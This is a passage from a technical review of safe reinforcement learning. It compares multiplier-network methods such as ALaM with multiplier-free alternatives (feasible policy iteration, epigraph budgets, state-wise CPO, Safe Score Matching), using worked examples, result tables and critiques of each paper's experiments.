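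$$\frac{1}{2\rho}\Big(\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F^{\pi}(s)\}^2-\lambda(s)^2\Big).$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $F$ is $\max\{0,\lambda+\rho F\}$, which is the marginal penalty on cost. With $\lambda=2$ and $\rho=5$, a violation of 0.3 immediately raises the penalty to 3.5, before the multiplier changes. If the state is 0.5 below its limit, the penalty is zero.

At the constrained optimum, the price must equal the optimal multiplier. ALaM therefore uses the current price as the target for the next multiplier:

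$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)=\max\{\lambda(s)+\rho F^{\pi}(s),\,0\}.$$

The state $s=5$ in the example on $[1,5]$ shows why the penalty helps. The preferred action is 5, the limit is 3 and the correct multiplier is 2. In the table, both methods start from a multiplier of zero, use a step size of 5 and choose the best action for their own Lagrangian in each round.

| Round | Dual ascent: multiplier | Dual ascent: action | Augmented: multiplier | Augmented: action |
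|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 | 1.67 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 1.94 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 10 | −5 | 1.99 | 3.00 |

Dual ascent cycles forever without the quadratic penalty, but adding it shrinks the multiplier's error by a factor of $1+\rho=6$ each round, because the policy has already corrected most of the violation before the multiplier is updated.

The penalty can also stabilise the policy updates. Suppose an agent minimises $-\tfrac12x^2$ for $x\ge0$, subject to $x\le1$. The solution is $x=1$ with a multiplier of 1. But the ordinary Lagrangian, $-\tfrac12x^2+(x-1)$, has a maximum at $x=1$, so gradient descent moves away from the solution even when the multiplier is correct. The penalty adds curvature $\rho$, which turns the maximum into a minimum if $\rho$ exceeds 1.

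Zhang and colleagues call this effect local convexity. It requires a large enough $\rho$ and does not help in directions that leave the constraint value unchanged. Stooke and colleagues point out another drawback. If the constraint is curved, the penalty adds a second term to the friction, and this term can be negative.

### How the penalty grows

ALaM increases $\rho$ when violations remain large. It computes

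$$v=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max\Big\{F^{\pi}(s),-\frac{\lambda(s)}{\rho}\Big\}^2\Big]}$$

and multiplies $\rho$ by 1.01 whenever $v>1/\rho$, up to a cap of 5. Going from 1 to 5 takes 162 increases. Zhang and colleagues argue that the cap prevents exploding gradients while still effectively guaranteeing that the constraint holds. The penalty alone cannot do that. With $\lambda=0$ and $\rho=5$, the action at $s=5$ is 3.33, and the multiplier has to remove the remaining violation.

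Apart from the cap, Dai and colleagues' method for scalar multipliers contains all these steps, including the elimination of the slack, the multiplier update and the growth rule. ALaM mainly adds the multiplier function, its way of training the network and a convergence proof for infinitely many constraints. *NLBAC*, which uses a neural differential equation, also applies an augmented Lagrangian to statewise barrier and stability constraints, because dual ascent is sensitive to its settings.

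### The algorithm and its settings

SAC-ALaM combines the method with soft actor-critic. To estimate a state's cost value, it draws five actions from the current policy, takes the higher of two critics' estimates for each action, and averages the results. The policy then minimises the usual soft actor-critic loss plus the quadratic expression above, while the multiplier network moves towards its target.

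| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, multiplier network | 0.00001 |
| Learning rate, other networks | 0.0001 |
| Policy updates between multiplier updates | 200 |
| Gradient steps in each multiplier update | 5 |
| Batch size | 256 |
| Hidden layers | 2, with 256 units each |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |

With these settings, the multiplier network changes at about 1/400 of the policy network's speed, allowing for learning rates and update intervals. In feasible actor-critic, the two networks changed at broadly similar speeds. The regression loss contains an extra factor of $2\rho$, but this is at most 10 and closes only part of the gap. The penalty complements the slow multiplier because it responds to a new violation at once. But some of ALaM's stability may simply come from slower multiplier updates.

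### Does regression differ from gradient ascent?

To avoid the distorted updates that Zhang and colleagues attribute to gradient ascent, ALaM trains the multiplier network by regression, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\lambda_w(s)-\lambda_{\text{target}}(s))^2\big]$$

while treating the target as a constant. Substituting the target shows that the first gradient step, with learning rate $\beta$, is

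$$w\leftarrow w+2\beta\rho\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max\Big\{F^{\pi}(s),-\frac{\lambda_w(s)}{\rho}\Big\}\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\Big].$$

Where the target is positive, the maximum is $F^{\pi}(s)$, so the state's contribution is the same as in dual ascent with a step size of $2\beta\rho$. The shared weights spread this first step across states as before.

The regression update differs from dual ascent where the target is zero. Suppose a safe state has a multiplier of 0.01 and is 0.1 below its limit. With $\rho=5$, dual ascent pulls the weights down in proportion to 0.1, whereas regression does so in proportion to only 0.002. Under regression, safe states with small multipliers therefore do less to erase the penalties of similar hazardous states. With a tolerance of 0.1 and non-negative cost estimates, this difference arises only for multipliers below 0.5. A softplus output has a similar effect.

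Regression could also help by taking many steps towards a fixed target. Suppose a hazardous state and a safe neighbour both have a multiplier of 1. Their similarity to each other is 0.8, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself. With $\rho=1$ and constraint values of 1 for the hazardous state and −0.2 for the safe one, their targets are 2 and 0.8. The next table shows the safe state's multiplier when each step moves the weights by 0.1 times the sum of the two states' contributions.

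| Gradient steps | Target held fixed | Target recomputed at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| 55 | 1.00 | 4.30 |
| 200 | 0.81 | 13.00 |

The hazard initially raises the safe state's multiplier, whether the target is fixed or recomputed from the latest weights. With a fixed target, later steps correct this error and the multiplier approaches 0.8. A recomputed target moves away as fast as the network approaches it, and the error keeps growing.

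The printed loss in SAC-ALaM uses the current weights $w$ in its target. With this loss, the five steps would be five steps of dual ascent, except that small multipliers are treated differently. The code may store the multipliers at the start of each update, as the theory requires, but the pseudocode does not show this. Even if it does store them, five steps would be too few in the example. The network would need a much longer fit to get close to its target and support the claim that regression reproduces the intended update.

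The ablation compares SAC-ALaM with a version that trains the multiplier network by gradient ascent, using five training runs for each. The gradient-ascent version oscillated more and performed worse on return and cost. The paper does not report how it matched the step sizes. With the same learning rate, the regression gradient would be up to ten times as large, so update speed may explain part of the difference. Matching the step sizes, and then testing fixed and moving targets separately, would show where the benefit comes from.

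### What the convergence proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for an idealised version of ALaM, in which the policy minimises the augmented Lagrangian exactly and the multiplier function equals its target after every round. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the lowest value of the ordinary Lagrangian that any policy can reach with multiplier $\lambda$. The proof shows that each update solves

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{g(\lambda)-\frac{1}{2\rho}\|\lambda-\lambda_k\|^2\Big\}.$$

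This is a proximal step, which improves the dual value while staying close to the previous multiplier. Unlike a gradient step, it cannot overshoot in a way that increases the distance from an optimum. For any optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$,

$$\|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda^*\|^2\le\|\lambda_k-\lambda^*\|^2-\|\lambda_{k+1}-\lambda_k\|^2.$$

The distance to $\lambda^*$ never increases, so the squared changes have a finite sum and the changes tend to zero. The multipliers then converge to an optimal multiplier, and any limit of the policies is safe and optimal.

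The multipliers converge only weakly, which means that their weighted averages over states converge but their values in individual states may not. For example, the functions $1+\sin(ks)$ converge weakly to 1 as $k$ grows, although they keep oscillating between 0 and 2. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the trained network's output in a particular state is that state's optimal multiplier.

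The assumptions are also demanding. The reward must be concave in the policy and the constraint convex in it. This requirement fails even in the earlier example of the agent with two starts. Both functions must also be strongly continuous, meaning that as a policy oscillates ever faster around some average action, its reward and constraint values must approach those of the policy that steadily takes that average action.

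Even the example on $[1,5]$ fails this condition. As $k$ grows, the actions $s+\sin(ks)$ average out to $s$, but their reward approaches −¼ instead of 0. Problems in which long trajectories smooth out rapid changes are more likely to satisfy the condition. But such smoothing also prevents the policy from producing every possible pattern of constraint changes, and the earlier guarantee of well-behaved multipliers relied on its being able to do so.

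The proof relies on an optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ but does not list its existence as an assumption. The earlier problem in which all states share one action satisfies the listed conditions but has no optimal square-integrable multiplier, so there is no $\lambda^*$ for the sequence to approach.

### When some states remain infeasible

If a state is infeasible, the problem also has no optimal multiplier, so the theorem does not apply. If the action in the example on $[1,5]$ cannot go below $s-1$, the violation at $s=5$ is at least 1. With $\rho=5$, the target there exceeds the current multiplier by at least 5 in every round. The published settings cap $\rho$ but not $\lambda$, so this growth continues until training ends.

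Infeasible states also affect the growth rule. In this example, they alone give $v\approx0.29$. Once $\rho$ passes about 3.5, the threshold $1/\rho$ falls below this value, and the algorithm keeps raising $\rho$ to its cap even if every feasible state meets its limit.

The quadratic penalty improves the response to such states. With a tolerance of 0.1, a state with a cost value of 10 has a constraint value of 9.9, so at $\rho=5$ the penalty immediately adds 49.5 to the weight on the constraint. This pushes the policy strongly away from the hazard without thousands of multiplier updates. The added weight disappears once the agent is safe, but the accumulated multiplier may remain high. With a limit of zero, the target can never be lower than the current multiplier, so regression does not remove the need for some tolerance.

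The penalty does not resolve the conflict between feasible and infeasible states that share a policy setting. In the earlier example with feasible state A and infeasible state B, the augmented Lagrangian also settles at $y=1$, where A violates its constraint, because B has the larger violation and therefore the larger multiplier in every round.

### Results on eight tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The robots had to move quickly under a speed limit, reach goals among obstacles, circle a track without leaving its boundaries, or press buttons while avoiding hazards. They trained each method five times on each task, with 4 million steps per run, and the default tolerance on the cost value was 0.1.

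Four of the seven baselines used Lagrangian methods with the same soft actor-critic base:

- SAC-Lag had a scalar multiplier.
- SAC-LagNet was feasible actor-critic under another name.
- SAC-PID used the PID update.
- ASAC adapted augmented PPO to soft actor-critic.

The other methods were SAC-FPI, which treats feasible and infeasible regions differently, and two on-policy methods, P3O and CRPO. The common base makes the Lagrangian comparison cleaner than in the original tests of feasible actor-critic.

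SAC-Lag and SAC-LagNet oscillated strongly. SAC-PID and ASAC reduced the oscillation but often reduced return as well. On the button tasks, SAC-Lag and the on-policy methods severely violated the constraints, while SAC-PID, SAC-LagNet and SAC-FPI were too conservative. SAC-ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost. On a circle task and a swimming task, which the paper examines more closely, SAC-ALaM was much steadier than SAC-LagNet and had fewer violations during training.

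The size of the improvement is harder to judge because the paper presents its results as curves and normalised scores. For each task, it averages the last tenth of training and rescales the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A cost range of 1 to 2 then looks the same as one of 1 to 100. The paper also cites SAC-ALaM's narrow confidence intervals across tasks as evidence of consistency, but any method near the top on every task will have similar normalised scores, even if its actual costs vary widely.

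The short training runs may also have disadvantaged the on-policy methods, which cannot reuse old data. Stooke and colleagues, for instance, trained their PPO-based method for 40 million steps on one of their harder tasks.

The comparison with SAC-LagNet changes both the Lagrangian and the multiplier's training loss. The paper does not say whether the baseline kept the original algorithm's late start and update schedule. The ablation keeps the quadratic penalty in both versions. A run with the penalty but no learned multiplier would show whether the network is needed, since $\rho F^{\pi}(s)$ already varies from state to state.

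As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have replicated these results or released a newer method for stabilising multiplier networks. Shengbo Eben Li co-authored both feasible actor-critic and ALaM, so the old method and its proposed replacement come from overlapping teams.

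## Enforcing constraints in every state without a multiplier network

A multiplier network learns its penalties from past violations, so these always lag somewhat behind the policy, and in infeasible states they never converge. Several methods enforce statewise constraints without such a network. Some still learn a number for each state, but that number does not grow with every violation.

### Reward inside the feasible region, safety outside it

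Policy iteration, the textbook method for unconstrained problems, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a step that identifies the states the current policy keeps safe. They do this with a feasibility function $F^\pi(s)$, which is zero in the policy's feasible region $X^\pi$ and positive elsewhere. One choice is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the first violation. If $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, the improved policy chooses

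$$\pi'(s)=\begin{cases}\arg\max_a\{\,r(s,a)+\gamma V^\pi(s') : s'\in X^\pi\} & \text{if } s\in X^\pi,\\ \arg\min_a F^\pi(s') & \text{if } s\notin X^\pi.\end{cases}$$

The timid driver never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², although the car can brake at 5 m/s². At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, the car is outside the driver's feasible region, so the improved policy delays the crash as long as possible by braking at full force. After 5 m the speed has fallen to 7.1 m/s with 10 m left, which is just enough for the timid driver to stop. From there the policy only has to keep the car inside the old region. If we ignore the rounding of time into steps, one round of improvement extends the timid driver's region to the largest feasible one.

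The region can never shrink. From any state in $X^\pi$, the old policy's own action leads back into $X^\pi$, so the restricted choice always has at least one option, and the new policy keeps every old state safe. Yang and colleagues also prove that the value inside the region never falls, and that after $k$ rounds

$$\|F^{\pi_k}-F^*\|_\infty\le\gamma^k\,\|F^{\pi_0}-F^*\|_\infty,$$

where $F^*$ is the lowest feasibility function any policy can reach. At $\gamma=0.99$ this bound still allows 37 per cent of the initial error after 100 rounds, but the car shows that progress can be much faster. Dual ascent has no comparable guarantee for the policies it passes through during training.

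The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, deterministic outcomes and exact calculations. With neural networks, Yang and colleagues treat a state-action pair as feasible if its predicted feasibility value $G$ is below 0.1, which still admits violations in the distant future. Inside the region, they add a barrier term to the policy's loss:

$$-\frac1t\log(0.1-G).$$

The slope of this term, $1/\big(t(0.1-G)\big)$, acts like a state-dependent multiplier computed by a formula instead of a network. With $t=1$, the slope is 10 at $G=0$ and 100 at $G=0.09$.

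Training raises $t$ by 10 per cent at regular intervals, which weakens the barrier everywhere except right next to the threshold. After 100 increases, the multiplier implied by the barrier exceeds 1 only when $G$ is within about 0.00007 of 0.1. No network is likely to estimate $G$ that precisely, so late in training the policy probably crosses the threshold occasionally, and the safety objective that applies beyond it has to return the policy to the safe side.

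The barrier does help when feasible and infeasible states conflict over a shared policy setting. In the earlier example, state A is safe when $y\le0.5$ and infeasible state B violates its limit by $2-y$. Dual ascent ends at $y=1$, where A is unsafe. If $F$ is the size of the violation and A's barrier is at $y=0.5$, the region-wise loss settles at $y=0.5-1/t$, which keeps A safe. This happens because B's weight is fixed, while A's barrier rises without limit as $y$ approaches 0.5. But it works only if A is safe when training starts. If training starts at $y=0.8$, for example, both states count as infeasible, their gradients cancel, and A stays in violation.

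Yang and colleagues tested the neural version on four control tasks from a grid of feasible starting states, with three training runs per task. The neural version never violated the constraints. Soft actor-critic with a scalar multiplier also had no violations on three tasks, but it violated the constraint in 8.9 per cent of episodes on the quadrotor task. CPO had no violations on the quadrotor or pendulum tasks, but the vehicle left its lane in every lane-keeping episode.

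None of those baselines used a multiplier network. The only comparison comes from work that does use one, the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, where feasible policy iteration was a baseline and was too conservative on the button tasks. Yujie Yang and Shengbo Eben Li co-authored both papers, so the comparison reflects a change in one group's preferred method more than a contest between rival groups.

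### A budget in place of a price

*Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Oswin So and Chuchu Fan, replaces the multiplier with a budget $z$. Here $J(x)$ is a cost to minimise, such as the total distance from a target, and $h(x)$ must not be positive:

$$\begin{aligned}&\min_x\;J(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x)\le0\\ =\;&\min_z\;z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_x\max\{h(x),\,J(x)-z\}\le0.\end{aligned}$$

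The maximum is zero or negative exactly when $x$ is safe and its cost is at most $z$. The smallest budget $z$ for which some $x$ meets this condition is therefore the cost of the best safe solution. This holds whenever a best safe solution exists, even without convexity or strong duality.

The earlier problem was to minimise $\tfrac12(a-5)^2$ subject to $a\le3$. For each budget $z$, the agent picks the action that minimises the larger of $a-3$ and $\tfrac12(a-5)^2-z$.

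| Budget $z$ | Action | Value of the maximum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.35 | 0.35 | budget too small |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0 | best safe solution |
| 4 | 2.39 | −0.61 | safe, but needlessly cautious |

The gradient of a Lagrangian is $\nabla J+\lambda\nabla h$, which grows with $\lambda$. The gradient of the maximum is either $\nabla J$ or $\nabla h$, depending on which term is larger. The budget affects which gradient applies but doesn't scale it, so the gradients stay bounded as long as $\nabla J$ and $\nabla h$ do. The budget also stays finite even when no finite multiplier works. If the cost in this example is the squared excess over 3, the Lagrangian needs an infinite multiplier, but $z=2$ still gives $a=3$.

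In a sequential problem, $h$ becomes the worst future violation, and each step's cost $l(s)$ comes out of the budget:

$$V(s,z)=\min_a\max\{h(s),\,V(s',\,z-l(s))\}.$$

The policy receives the remaining budget as an input, so its actions can also depend on how much it has already used. So and Fan train it with PPO on random budgets between zero and an estimated maximum. After training, they search for the smallest safe budget at a sample of states and fit a network $z^*(s)$ to the results. The method still uses a state-dependent auxiliary network, but this one learns from fixed labels after the policy has stopped changing, which breaks the feedback loop that makes multipliers oscillate. In an infeasible state, where no budget is safe, the search would end at the maximum, and the policy would prioritize safety.

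The largest test simulated an F16 fighter jet that had to settle at low altitude inside a narrow flight corridor. Some of the starting states may have been infeasible.

| Method | Safe episodes (%) | Episodes that settled in the target band (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar multiplier, limit of zero | 82.7 | 1.2 |
| Budget of 0 in every state | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Budget of 1.8 in every state | 85.6 | 2.2 |
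| Learned budget $z^*(s)$ | 82.3 | 84.3 |

A constant budget has the same weakness as a constant multiplier. A budget high enough to be safest makes the jet too cautious to finish the task. The learned budget was slightly less safe than the constant budget of 1.8, a difference that So and Fan attribute to approximation errors in the network.

So and Fan also tested the joint certificate method of Ma and colleagues, which uses a multiplier network, after rebuilding it on PPO. On a double integrator, it was safe in every episode but reached and held the target in 18 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the epigraph method. On the simulated hopper, it was never safe and held the target in 8 per cent of episodes, far behind the epigraph method. So and Fan suspect that a safety index with three parameters is too simple for complicated unsafe sets. If so, the poor results are evidence against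 the certificate more than against the multipliers.

The epigraph method requires the policy to learn to act under every budget, although it will use only one in any given state. PPO also needs a simulator, and the theory assumes deterministic dynamics with no model error. However, an upper bound on the cost is easier to estimate than one on a multiplier, because the cost has familiar units. In 2025, Zhang, So and colleagues extended the method to teams of agents that each act on their own information.

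### The worst cost so far as part of the state

A maximum over time is awkward for standard algorithms, which work with sums. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* converts one into the other by adding the largest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state. At each step the agent is charged only for exceeding its previous worst:

$$\sum_t\max\{c_t-M_t,\,0\}=\max_t c_t,\qquad M_0=0.$$

If the costs are 1, 3, 2 and 5, the charges are 1, 2, 0 and 2, which add up to 5, the largest cost. The constraint on the worst cost therefore becomes an ordinary undiscounted cumulative constraint. The running maximum also provides the memory that closed the duality gap in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' peak-cost example.

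The algorithm then improves the policy inside a trust region, which limits each update to a small change in the policy. For such small changes, approximations of reward and cost are accurate enough to bound how much reward an update can lose and how large the expected worst cost can become. These bounds apply during training as well as at the end.

However, *Learn With Imagination* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers an expected value. A start state with a low worst cost can therefore still offset one whose worst cost exceeds the limit. The method no longer averages over time, but it still averages over start states and random outcomes, unless the limit is zero. A successor, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), aims to satisfy the constraints with high probability.

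Early in training, a random policy may also be so unsafe that no update within the trust region satisfies the constraint. Yang and colleagues point out that CPO, the method this kind of update is based on, then ignores reward until the policy is safe. To handle early violations, *Learn With Imagination* adds a filter that replaces unsafe actions during training. It still constrains the violations the policy would have caused unfiltered, so that the final policy can run without the filter.

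### Policies that can choose between separate safe routes

A drone facing a pillar can pass on the left or the right. Most of the policies discussed so far choose actions from a bell-shaped distribution with one peak. Such a policy cannot make both routes likely without sometimes steering at the pillar. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into an action over several small steps, so its action distribution can have several separate peaks.

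FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) combines a diffusion policy with reachability for offline learning, where the agent learns from fixed, recorded data and cannot experiment. It uses a regression that gives more weight to low values to estimate the lowest violation achievable with the kinds of action in the data. The policy then imitates the recorded actions selectively, favouring high reward in feasible states and low violation in infeasible ones. FISOR needs no multiplier, but its policy can only be as good as the actions in the data.

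Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, apply the same split to an agent that collects its own data. With a reward critic $Q$ and a critic $Q_h$ for the worst future violation, the target distribution of actions is

$$\pi^*(a\,|\,s)\propto\begin{cases}e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}\ \text{if } Q_h(s,a)\le0,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{in feasible states},\\ e^{-\beta Q_h(s,a)} & \text{in infeasible states}.\end{cases}$$

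The gradient of $\log\pi^*$ with respect to the action is either $\alpha\nabla_aQ$ or $-\beta\nabla_aQ_h$, and the diffusion policy learns to follow it. To decide which case applies, the algorithm usually samples an action from the policy, adds seven random variations of it and checks whether any of the eight has $Q_h \le 0$.

Li and colleagues prove that this target is optimal when the critics are fixed and the objective includes a bonus for randomness. They also show that if the error in $Q_h$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the test wrongly accepts only states whose true safety value lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. They do not prove that training converges or that $\varepsilon$ is small.

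Li and colleagues' baselines include reachable actor-critic, the multiplier-network method of Yu and colleagues, so their experiments are the most direct recent comparison. They ran every method themselves, five times on each of two tasks where a robot must move fast but stay under a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps over the limit in a 1,000-step episode, and the table gives means and standard deviations.

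| Method | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Score Matching | 2754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 |
| Reachable actor-critic (multiplier network) | 5014 ± 3781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 |
| Iterative reachability estimation | 2323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 |
| CAL (scalar multiplier) | 2631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 |
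| ALGD (scalar multiplier, diffusion policy) | 2695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 |

CAL and ALGD were trained with an allowance of 25 steps over the limit, which partly explains their higher costs. Iterative reachability estimation was trained for ten times as many steps as the others.

The multiplier network's average on HalfCheetah combines two very different outcomes. In two of the five runs, the multiplier fell too far, to about zero, and the robot broke the speed limit at almost every step. The multiplier could fall because safety values can be negative. Judging from the mean and standard deviation, the other three runs had almost no violations.

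Li and colleagues used their own port of reachable actor-critic and retuned it, because its original settings were meant for runs three times as long. Their method also had settings specific to these tasks. The failures may therefore be partly due to the tuning, although needing careful tuning is itself a weakness.

*Safe Score Matching* had the best tracking or stabilisation result on three flight-control tasks, by each task's main measure. On the F16 task, reachable actor-critic and the epigraph method came closest, but they more often predicted that a starting state was safe when it led to a violation. For a quadrotor flying near its altitude limits, iterative reachability estimation made better safety predictions than the new method. On another quadrotor task, reachable actor-critic needed 4 million steps to converge, compared with 1 million for the new method.

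Part of the advantage comes from the diffusion policy. Li and colleagues tested a scalar multiplier with each kind of policy on a navigation task where a car drives to goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 5. The bell-shaped policy had a reward of 30.9 and a cost of 8.3. The diffusion policy had a reward of 36.3 and a cost of 1.6, close to the full method's 36.1 and 1.0. On this task, changing the policy class mattered far more than removing the multiplier. Nobody appears to have tested a diffusion policy with a multiplier network. That test would show whether the network or the bell-shaped policy limits the older methods.

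### What a local price of safety is worth

A multiplier function shows how much reward the agent loses to the constraint in each state. In the earlier example with $s$ uniform on $[1,5]$, the multiplier is largest at $s=5$, where it equals 2, so a designer who can relax the limit in only one place should do it there. A safety value cannot guide this choice, because it measures how close the agent comes to a violation and would be the same if the reward were ten times as large.

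The alternative methods can recover some of this information with extra work. If the limit is $d$, the smallest safe budget at $s=5$ is $\tfrac12(5-d)^2$, which falls from 2 to 1.805 when the limit rises from 3 to 3.1. The rate of change is about −2, which is the multiplier with its sign reversed. Someone using the epigraph form could therefore estimate the multiplier by solving the problem at two limits. The barrier in feasible policy iteration also implies a multiplier, though that multiplier depends on the current value of $t$.

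Multipliers can also handle more kinds of constraint. Feasible policy iteration and *Safe Score Matching* are built for rules that the agent must never break. To enforce a limit such as danger in at most 10 per cent of steps, they need an extra state variable that tracks the remaining allowance, whereas a multiplier network can penalise the expected cost directly. A multiplier network can be added to an existing actor-critic algorithm with one more network and one more loss, and its penalty can rise gradually near a hazard instead of switching objectives at an estimated boundary.

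The multiplier's value is meaningful only if training has converged, and convergence takes considerable care. Zhang and colleagues propose using the trained multipliers to monitor risk. But in the two failed HalfCheetah runs, such a monitor would have shown almost no risk while the robot exceeded the speed limit at nearly every step.
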